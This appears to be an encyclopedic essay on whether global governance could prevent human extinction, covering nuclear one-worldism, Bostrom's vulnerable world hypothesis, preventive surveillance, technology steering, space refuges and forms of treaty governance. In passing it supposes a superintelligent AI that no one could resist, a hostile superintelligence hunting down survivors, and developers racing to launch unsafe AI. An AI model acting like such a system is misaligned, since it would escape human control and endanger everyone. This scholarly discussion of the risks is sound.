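# Could global governance prevent human extinction?

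## What would it mean for governance to prevent extinction?

Global governance is any arrangement that makes states act on problems they share, with or without a world government. Since 1945, some scientists, philosophers and scholars of international relations have argued that humanity's survival depends on it, because the gravest threats to the species now come from its own technology. Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that humans have survived asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to cause extinction in the next hundred. Humans have no comparable record of surviving advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. People could in principle decide not to create these dangers, but the difficulty is finding institutions that could hold every government, company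 and laboratory to that decision.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

Extinction risk is the chance that the human species dies out. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Karim Jebari and Julia Adler, 2025) treats it as one part of existential risk, a broader concept that Bostrom introduced in 2002. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A stable global regime that permanently blocked all further progress would qualify, even if everyone survived. So would a rich and technically advanced society with a terrible flaw that nobody could ever fix. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

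The collapse of civilization is different from extinction. A war could wreck the world's cities, industries and governments and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild, even after a global thermonuclear war, so he counts collapse as an existential catastrophe only if something prevents recovery, such as the loss of a resource that rebuilding requires. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and only the second war would end humanity's chance to live through them. The philosopher James Lenman, by contrast, has argued that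 it hardly matters when humanity ends, provided the end does not come too soon.

An institution that kept the peace among most countries most of the time would save many lives but might do little to prevent extinction, because extinction would probably require an all-out war between great powers or something worse than war.

### Government, governance and anarchy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. Its strongest form is a world state, which has a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole planet. Global governance is a much broader term that also includes treaties, inspectorates and international courts, with a world state as its most extreme form. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter uses the term for "collective organization and regulation without coercion" by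 networks of officials, judges and regulators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts.

Jebari and Adler use their own term, "world system of governance", for global institutions that would settle disputes, make cooperation much easier and end the security competition between great powers. Such a system could be a voluntary union of sovereign states or a full world state, and they hold that the two are quite similar with respect to extinction risk. That claim is contestable because a union that members can leave offers weaker protection than a state they cannot, though the union is also much less frightening.

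Today's world has neither. Scholars of international relations describe it as anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can enforce rules. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. States trade and sign treaties, and theorists of the "English school" argue that they form a society with its own norms. The world is still anarchic despite the United Nations, because the UN's members have never accepted it as an authority above them.

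In 1651 Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for submitting to a sovereign, but he did not think it applied to states. He reasoned that individuals without a government live in misery, whereas a state can protect its subjects' work and property even with no power above it, so people have less reason to want a world sovereign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that modern weapons make states as vulnerable to one another as Hobbes's individuals were, so states now have the same reason to accept restraint. Much of the later dispute is over whether that is right, or whether the threat of retaliation still lets a state protect its people.

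Anarchy matters here because it leaves a collective-action problem unsolved. In such a problem, each member who acts well bears the burden alone, while the whole group shares the benefit. Suppose that each of ten states could give up a dangerous line of research, and that each state that did so would lose 3 units of benefit but make all ten states, itself included, safer by 1 unit. One state's restraint would then produce 10 units of safety for a loss of 3. But that state would be 2 units worse off, so a government that considered only its own interests would continue the research. If all ten did the same, each would miss the net gain of 7 units that restraint by all would have brought it.

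Within a country, a government can escape the trap with taxes and laws. Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to do the same, for instance by imposing taxes or sanctions on countries that will not cut their emissions, which no one has the power to do under anarchy. Bostrom thinks extinction is an especially bad case, because most of the people who would gain from preventing it are not yet born and cannot pay for it. Even a world state would collect only the small part of the benefit that falls to people now living. A world government could therefore stop countries from leaving the work to one another and still spend too little on safety.

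### Where the idea came from

Dante argued for a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, and Immanuel Kant for a federation of free states in 1795, both to end war. The atomic bomb gave people a new reason to want global governance. The American editor Norman Cousins published the essay "Modern Man Is Obsolete" on 18 August 1945, twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Modern Man is Obsolete* (2017) recommends it as required reading. Also in 1945, the writer Emery Reves attacked the nation-state as "the modern Bastille". Robert Oppenheimer, Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard contributed to the collection *One World or None*, and Nobel laureates wrote about half of its essays, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*. Einstein wanted a world government with sole control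 of offensive weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, in the Baruch Plan, which failed.

*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) calls this school of thought "nuclear one-worldism". Its members argue that nuclear weapons have changed the human situation so radically that survival requires an equally radical change in political order, above all in the role of the state. They disagree about what should replace the present order. Some want a world state, while others fear that it would decay into a despotism nobody could check. Deudney finds that such views dominated the debate from 1945 to about 1960. They took hold before the superpowers had large arsenals or the hydrogen bomb existed, largely because people expected an atomic war soon.

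The harshest version came from the American political writer James Burnham. In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) distinguished extinction from collapse. He considered the annihilation of all human life possible but improbable, and the destruction of civilization in one or two atomic wars "rather probable". He argued that scrapping the bombs would achieve nothing, because the same science would produce them again. Two or more powers could not safely share them either, since the leaders of each would know that another might destroy them without warning and would conclude that they had to strike first. A single authority therefore had to hold a monopoly on the weapons. A United Nations commission could not do this while its members kept their sovereignty. A world government could, and Burnham thought it the best solution, but he judged that peoples would never create one by consent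 in the time available. Separate communities had hardly ever merged voluntarily, and the apparent exceptions had shared a culture and faced a common enemy, while the world as a whole has no common culture and no outside enemy. The only remaining option was a world empire, imposed at least partly by force, and only the United States and the Soviet Union were in a position to found it.

Later events count against the step about striking first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it and the United States then threatened each other with nuclear weapons for four decades, but neither attacked. Some commentators had expected fear of retaliation to prevent an attack, and Burnham had dismissed them as foolish. One-worlders reply, in Deudney's summary, that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people realized at the time, and that the outcome owed a good deal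 to luck. One forty-year period cannot establish how likely war was. Burnham's doubts about consent have held up better, because no group of great powers has since given up its sovereignty.

The movement faded as the Cold War set in. Soviet leaders rejected Western plans for a world federation as a cover for American capitalism, and strategists turned to how many weapons deterrence required. But *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, a 2008 essay, recounts that Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two leading American realists, concluded around 1960 that the nuclear revolution had made a world state logically necessary. Realists ordinarily regard anarchy as permanent, but *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) traces this conclusion to their own concern with fear and survival. Niebuhr nonetheless worried that a world without deeper social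 bonds could be governed only by authoritarian means.

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) extended the argument beyond nuclear weapons. He wrote that, for the first time, a species on Earth had become able to wipe itself out, and he imagined the same happening on many planets. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan also listed when humans invented dangerous technologies and when they understood them. Humans had nuclear weapons by 1945, but scientists did not work out the global effects of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Limits that wait for full understanding may therefore come decades late. Sagan was unsure whether quarrelling nations could agree on limits at all, and he urged settling other worlds as insurance.

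The most abstract account of what such a civilization would need is the singleton, which Bostrom (2006) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could resist. A moral code might also qualify if everybody followed it and nobody gained by breaking it. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on any particular institution, but it leaves open how much of a singleton's power would be needed to prevent extinction.

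### Four questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups criticisms of world government into doubts about whether it is necessary, feasible or desirable. When the aim is to prevent extinction, one can also doubt whether any arrangement would last long enough. Someone can answer yes to some of these questions and no to others.

Many nuclear strategists think such governance is unnecessary. Some regard the bomb as one more weapon that states can manage with better strategy, and others rely on deterrence, stabilized by arms control. The need for global governance may also depend on the danger. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could defend the whole planet against asteroids, while abandoning a dangerous line of research might require every state's cooperation, since "a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration". He later went further and proposed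 the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

States may not be able to build an institution just because they need it. Burnham compares this to telling an alcoholic that drink is bad for him, which does not stop him drinking. The historian Campbell Craig accepts that only a world state could solve the nuclear problem for good, but argues that states will refuse one if a rival would dominate it. On his view, a world state is necessary but, for now, unachievable.

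To prevent extinction, governance would have to keep the risk low for many centuries. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. The figure is a judgment and could be far off, but if the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%. Halving the risk would reduce that only to about 58%. Reducing it to 1% would require cutting the risk to about one in a thousand per century and keeping it there for all ten centuries. According to The Spectator's review of his book (1947), even Burnham did not believe that a world federation under American leadership could guarantee permanent peace.

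Global governance might do more harm than it prevents. Jean-Jacques Rousseau suspected in 1756 that the upheaval needed to create a European federation might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism". Bostrom argues that when a single state goes bad, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave and its neighbours may serve as an example, but a bad singleton would face none of these checks. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Universal Republic*, argues that a democratic world state could endure without becoming a despotism. The disagreement matters because a tyranny that could never be overthrown would itself be an existential catastrophe. A world government that removed a 5% risk of extinction but created a 10% risk of permanent tyranny could leave humanity's prospects worse.

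## Which dangers call for global governance, and which could be met without it?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known attempt to work out which dangers call for global governance. It describes the kinds of technology that the present world order could not survive, and the new powers over individuals or states that would be enough to cope with each.

### The urn of inventions

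Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* recounts that Bertrand Russell raised a similar worry in 1945, when he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could go on existing or was bound to destroy itself. He answered that the world had to abolish war, because making it rare would not be enough.

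A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the idea. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the researchers it expelled would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars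 with nuclear weapons until society is too shattered for anyone to build another bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story of "easy nukes". It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

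- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
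- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The condition is broader than anarchy among states because it also covers states' limited ability to stop individuals from doing harm within their borders. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders.

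Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He set the bar below extinction because he thought losses on that scale were already bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were in no danger of dying out. An argument about extinction also needs the premises that either some attainable technology could kill everyone or the survivors of a collapse could never recover, and that such an outcome is likely under present conditions.

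The easy-nukes story does not supply those premises, because the bombing stops once the survivors can no longer make bombs. It would become an existential catastrophe only if, every time people rebuilt far enough to make glass and electricity, they rediscovered the bomb and collapsed again. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but sets it aside. He considers even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

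### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a germ in that year that would kill billions after one release, Bostrom expects that civilization would fall within a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

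In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. Many people in the technology industry were warning of this, citing guns, germs, planes and computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quoted Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had compared weapons by an index of lethality. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. The AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

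That is evidence against a gradual slide into easy mass destruction, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, the kind the urn is meant to represent. A chart of bomb sizes up to 1944 would have given no hint of Hiroshima. This evidence also leaves aside the dangers from governments, which can already kill hundreds of millions of people. Hanson's other worry is harder to answer. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he thinks the same may be true of unlikely, extreme scenarios. People can imagine some that call for more government and others that call for less, and they have no good way to weigh them against each other.

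In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower hid some missiles in submarines that the other was thought unable to find, so neither could attack without expecting a devastating reply. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have survived fairly well, while the other would have lost everything. Each government might then have attacked only out of fear that the other was about to.

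The harm can also be uncertain. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations ruled this out. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of this happening and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligent AI, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

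In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, such as money or convenience, and the harm adds up to a disaster even if no one intends it. Bostrom's example is a world whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that normal economic activity warms the planet by 15 or 20°C.

The last kind, Type-0, is an unforeseen accident. A physics experiment might convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even when perfectly coordinated,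 because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

| Vulnerability | Example | Who does the damage | What would stabilize the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | An experiment destroys the planet by accident | People who expect no harm | Better risk assessment, and a way to make others heed it |
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals and small groups | Preventive policing, plus global governance if any state refuses to police |
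| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Millions of people and firms | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |

On this account, global governance is indispensable when the danger comes from actions that states have reason to take. Police cannot stop their own government from launching a first strike. Stronger control at home could even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their people. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could send inspectors or keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated. Bostrom says that the solution becomes "trivial" once effective global governance exists. This is true because he uses "effective" to mean having the power to enforce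 such a ban, which leaves open how hard that power would be to create.

Governments could each regulate their own polluters, and could fine them afterwards because emissions do their damage slowly. But each government would prefer to leave the cost to others, so getting enough of them to act is hard. The danger from small groups with a doomsday germ calls for both monitoring within countries and global governance to get every country to do it. A country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else, even if it were otherwise well governed.

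The power Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and manage the worst shared problems, but it would not have to make states cooperate on anything else. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a rescue plan in an emergency would do as well as a world federation.

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), proposes a fifth route to devastation that involves no black ball. Useful technologies come to depend on one another, and each new dependency is another thing that can fail. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F<sub>i</sub>* in a given period, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *F<sub>N</sub>*). With 50 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, that is about 39%. A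 farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals may now need satellites, microchips and remote servers, and thousands of farms may need the same ones. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Manheim hypothesizes that if this interdependence keeps growing indefinitely, a shock big enough to bring everything down becomes almost certain.

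Policing would be useless here, because nobody intends any harm. Global governance might help for the same reason it helps with emissions. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it spends less on backups than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Manheim also recommends restricting some technologies and deliberately investing in others that make systems more resilient. He acknowledges that the hypothesis rests on assumptions that could fail. Fragility would stop growing if new technology came to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, or if society became so rich that backups cost almost nothing. The argument is also about collapse rather than extinction. Broken supply chains could starve a great many people, but they would not by themselves kill those who can grow their own food.

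### What preventive policing would have to achieve

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. One in a million is about 8,000 people in a world of just over 8 billion. If each of them tried once to use a black-ball technology and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed.

The harm from eight successful attacks depends on the weapon. If each destroyed a city of 10 million people, 80 million would die, or about 1% of humanity. That would be one of the worst events in history but well below Bostrom's threshold. If each attacker could instead release a germ capable of killing everyone, one success could be enough to cause extinction. Stopping 99.99% of attackers would leave an average of 0.8 successes and, if the attempts were independent, a 55% chance of at least one. To reduce that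 chance to 1%, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000, and later generations would bring new attackers. Police forces could plausibly make easy nukes survivable while being far less reliable than they would need to be against an extinction weapon.

To illustrate what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" and gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. If the cost fell to about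 $140 per person a year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent it. Bostrom says much less in his sketch about whether software could tell a terrorist's laboratory work from a student's, and the arithmetic above shows how few mistakes it could make if a weapon could cause extinction. He acknowledges that the answer depends on the technology: how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the steps are and whether they resemble things people have good reason to do.

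Milder measures would reduce some of the same risks. Governments could vet the staff of certain laboratories, or have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Such controls work while a technology is still difficult and needs special equipment. But a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, as Bostrom notes of the existing rules on dangerous pathogens, so even modest laboratory controls work better if countries agree on them.

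Bostrom thinks that it could be too late to start building a surveillance system or a global authority once a black ball has appeared. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and disarmament would have saved them trillions of dollars, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited reductions. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days if a laboratory published a result and a blogger worked out how anyone could use it to kill. Sometimes there might be no warning period, because people could deny the danger or officials could not explain it without revealing how to cause it.

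Bostrom proposes building the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism" that someone could later activate. The case for building it in advance is most convincing for discoveries that spread quickly and need no rare materials, and less convincing for harms that build up over decades. Bostrom himself mentions that governments successfully dealt with the thinning of the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol after scientists had found the problem.

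### Could people steer technology instead?

People might try to avoid inventing things that are too dangerous to live with. Bostrom dismisses a complete halt to technology because it would require invention to stop almost everywhere, and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Halting only the dangerous parts is more attractive, but the mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that it could work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his argument that the branches of technology and science are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would stop the dangerous parts. He thought governments could keep military science secret for perhaps five years.

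Bostrom himself suggests "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies down and speeding up those that protect against them. This could help even if people eventually build everything that can be built, because a vaccine that arrives before a new germ is far more useful than one that arrives after it. He would discourage work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, for example, because an easier route to bomb fuel would remove one of the main barriers to making nuclear weapons, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. He would encourage better ways to monitor disease and detect secret weapons programmes.

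Funding protective research takes much less cooperation than slowing a dangerous technology. Any government or foundation can fund such research on its own. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes low-emission technology as its precedent, which shows how much this approach can achieve. Once clean power is cheaper than coal, a country has a selfish reason to switch, and the collective-action problem becomes much smaller. But a country that slows a dangerous technology alone may only give a rival the lead.

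*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a formal reason to slow down even when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. In its model, people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because they cannot reverse it, but they are impatient and so dislike waiting. Going slowly now lets them halt later if they learn that the danger is too great, and a regulator can use a speed limit to restrain firms that would otherwise take risks that the rest of society would bear. But a national regulator that adopted a limit would still have no way to slow down firms abroad.

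Delaying one dangerous technology can also increase the risk from others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that countries may fail to coordinate on delaying every risky technology at once, and discusses delaying advanced AI alone. An extra year could reduce the total risk by giving researchers more time to make AI safe. But each further year of research would probably achieve less than the one before, and another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive in the meantime. At some point, waiting longer would add more risk than it removed.

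All of these policies assume that people can recognize a dangerous technology before they have it, and the urn metaphor suggests that they cannot. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says he thinks the metaphor is misleading here. Engineers develop technologies step by step from earlier ones, so he believes researchers could map which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to car repair. A good mechanic does not know every one of a modern car's tens of thousands of parts, but knows roughly what each group of parts does and which groups are likely to fail.

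However, a mechanic has seen thousands of cars break down, while nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention. Ćirković answers doubts about complexity with a list of confident predictions that turned out wrong, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever know what distant stars are made of. Those errors do not show that sceptics are wrong in this case. A detailed map would also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous knowledge. Even if the map worked, governments would still have to keep people away from the branches marked as deadly. Mapping would make global governance better informed, and might make it less sweeping, but would not replace it.

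### Changing people's motives

Another approach is to reduce the number of people or governments who want to do the damage. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. In the earlier example of 8,000 people, if the number needed could be anything from one to 8,000, with every doubling equally likely, cutting the residual to 4,000 would help only if the number needed lay between 4,000 and 8,000. That is one doubling out of about thirteen, so the risk would fall by roughly 8%. If a single person could use a weapon to kill everyone, the residual would have to fall to zero.

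Ćirković is more hopeful, because he thinks the residual is not a fixed group. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković recommends deradicalization, and warns that surveillance could produce the very people it is meant to catch. The novel is not evidence of how common this would be, and whether surveillance made the world safer would depend on the size of the effect. If police stopped 999 in every 1,000 attackers, surveillance would have to multiply the number of attackers by a thousand to cancel out the benefit. If police stopped only half, doubling the number would be enough.

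When the danger comes from a few states, changing motives looks more useful. Bostrom observes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. If two or three governments changed their attitudes, there could be less need for a global institution, though a later government could change back.

Greater altruism is also unlikely to prevent harms that millions of people cause together. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that half of humanity would do it to save less than 1%. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2%, they would avert disaster only where the saving fell between the old threshold and 2%.

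### Defences, refuges and other planets

If people invent an affordable way to stop a weapon from doing unacceptable damage, they no longer need to stop everyone from using it. Spreading defences to keep the peace is an old idea. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era that developed and taught defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, in order to make aggression impractical. Modern equivalents include better air filters and early detection of outbreaks. These would make an engineered pandemic less deadly whoever released it, and a country could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

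Some weapons may have no adequate defence, even with the most advanced technology possible. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be among them. Defences can also make a confrontation between states more dangerous. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, reports his view that missile defences encourage rivals to develop new weapons that can get past them.

Refuges are meant to keep some people alive through a catastrophe rather than prevent it. A sealed shelter for a few thousand people might outlast a pandemic, and food stockpiles might carry a population through several years of failed harvests after a nuclear war. One country could pay for either. Neither would save the billions of people outside, so they would hardly reduce the risk of devastation as Bostrom defines it, but they could greatly reduce the risk of extinction. They would be of little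 use against a danger that outlasted their supplies or could hunt down survivors, as a hostile superintelligence might.

Sagan and many others have hoped that settlements on other worlds would be the ultimate refuge. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* sets out the case that an advanced society in space could survive an asteroid impact, a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a pandemic on Earth and repopulate the planet, so these disasters would not cause human extinction. Ćirković also considers settlement the strongest protection against almost all such risks, partly because people could test dangerous technologies far from everyone else. He concedes that settlement is not a near-term prospect. A settlement that still depended on supplies from Earth would not last long after a catastrophe that ended them.

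Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that "space colonization is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided". He expects colonies to grow apart from Earth and from one another, and to fight. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth could in time push one towards it. Under military pressure from space, governments on Earth might abandon arms-control treaties, and a world government that would otherwise have had no enemies might turn totalitarian. Over longer periods, colonists could evolve into new species with little concern for humans, and more societies experimenting with more technologies would create dangers that nobody can foresee. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* gives AI as an example, since Earth could not prevent a distant colony from building a dangerous system.

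The Space Review objects that Deudney never compares these dangers with those of staying on one planet, and never puts numbers on them. It also considers asteroids poor weapons, because changing an asteroid's arrival time by a few minutes is enough to make it miss the Earth, whereas hitting the Earth takes precise aim, often years ahead, while astronomers watch. Nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to steer precisely and much easier to hide. A government at war would therefore probably not choose asteroids, but someone who wanted to kill everybody might, because a large enough asteroid might succeed where nuclear weapons would leave survivors. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist who favours settlement, supports Deudney on the danger of asteroid weapons in a review of *Dark Skies* (2022). Crawford thinks that if rivalry between worlds went unchecked, a deliberate strike would almost certainly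 be more probable over the next few centuries than a natural impact big enough to destroy civilization.

Crawford proposes extending government into space, with a federal world government taking in each colony from the start, much as the United States took in Hawaii. Messages can already cross the solar system faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787, and a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. Inspectors or police would still need months to get there, so a colony could break the rules for a long time before anyone arrived to stop it. Earth would also find it hard to govern a colony independent enough to survive without it.

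Deudney would rather humanity gave up space colonization for at least the next several centuries, until it has learned to control nuclear weapons and look after Earth. Law & Liberty doubts that a ban could be enforced. A great power might want to be first on Mars for prestige or a lasting economic or military advantage, and it is unclear what the other parties would be willing to do to stop it.

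## What could global governance of dangerous technologies look like?

Proposals for governing dangerous technologies differ mainly in how much power they would take away from states. A world state would hold every weapon of war itself. At the other extreme, states would keep all their power and restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Several other forms lie in between. From most to least centralized, the range looks like this:

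| Form | Who decides | Who holds force | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | One global government | The world state alone | All weapons of war, and whatever else its laws cover |
| Dominant power | One national government | That government | Whatever it chooses to forbid |
| Mutual restraint | Separate authorities that must agree | States, but none can use its worst weapons alone | Weapons, missiles and the speed of their use |
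| International agency | A board that states appoint | States | A scarce ingredient, such as uranium |
| Treaty with inspection | The members, usually by consensus | States | The items and activities that the treaty lists |
| Overlapping regimes | Many bodies, none of them supreme | States | A different part of the problem in each case |
| Threat of sabotage | Each state for itself | States | Rivals' most dangerous projects |

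Real designs often mix these forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty that combines inspection, licensing and the threat of force.

### A world state

Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that a world state would need a monopoly of force. In this he follows the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who predicts that a world state will eventually form. Without that monopoly, a world government could not make a nuclear-armed country obey, so a serious dispute would eventually lead to war or to the government's collapse. The state could otherwise be fairly weak. It would have to take all nuclear weapons from existing states and stop smaller groups from building new ones, but it could leave matters such as schools and health care to its member nations.

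Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to reduce the risks from nuclear war, severe warming, AI, biological weapons, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nearly all the causes they list are conflict, competition or distrust between states. They include asteroids because Sagan argued that a system for deflecting them would add to the danger unless global institutions created enough trust.

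They say much less about lone attackers because they think terrorism is unlikely to cause extinction. That may be true with today's weapons, but a world state would still need effective police to stop someone from releasing a doomsday germ of the kind Bostrom imagines, and its own scientists could cause extinction by accident.

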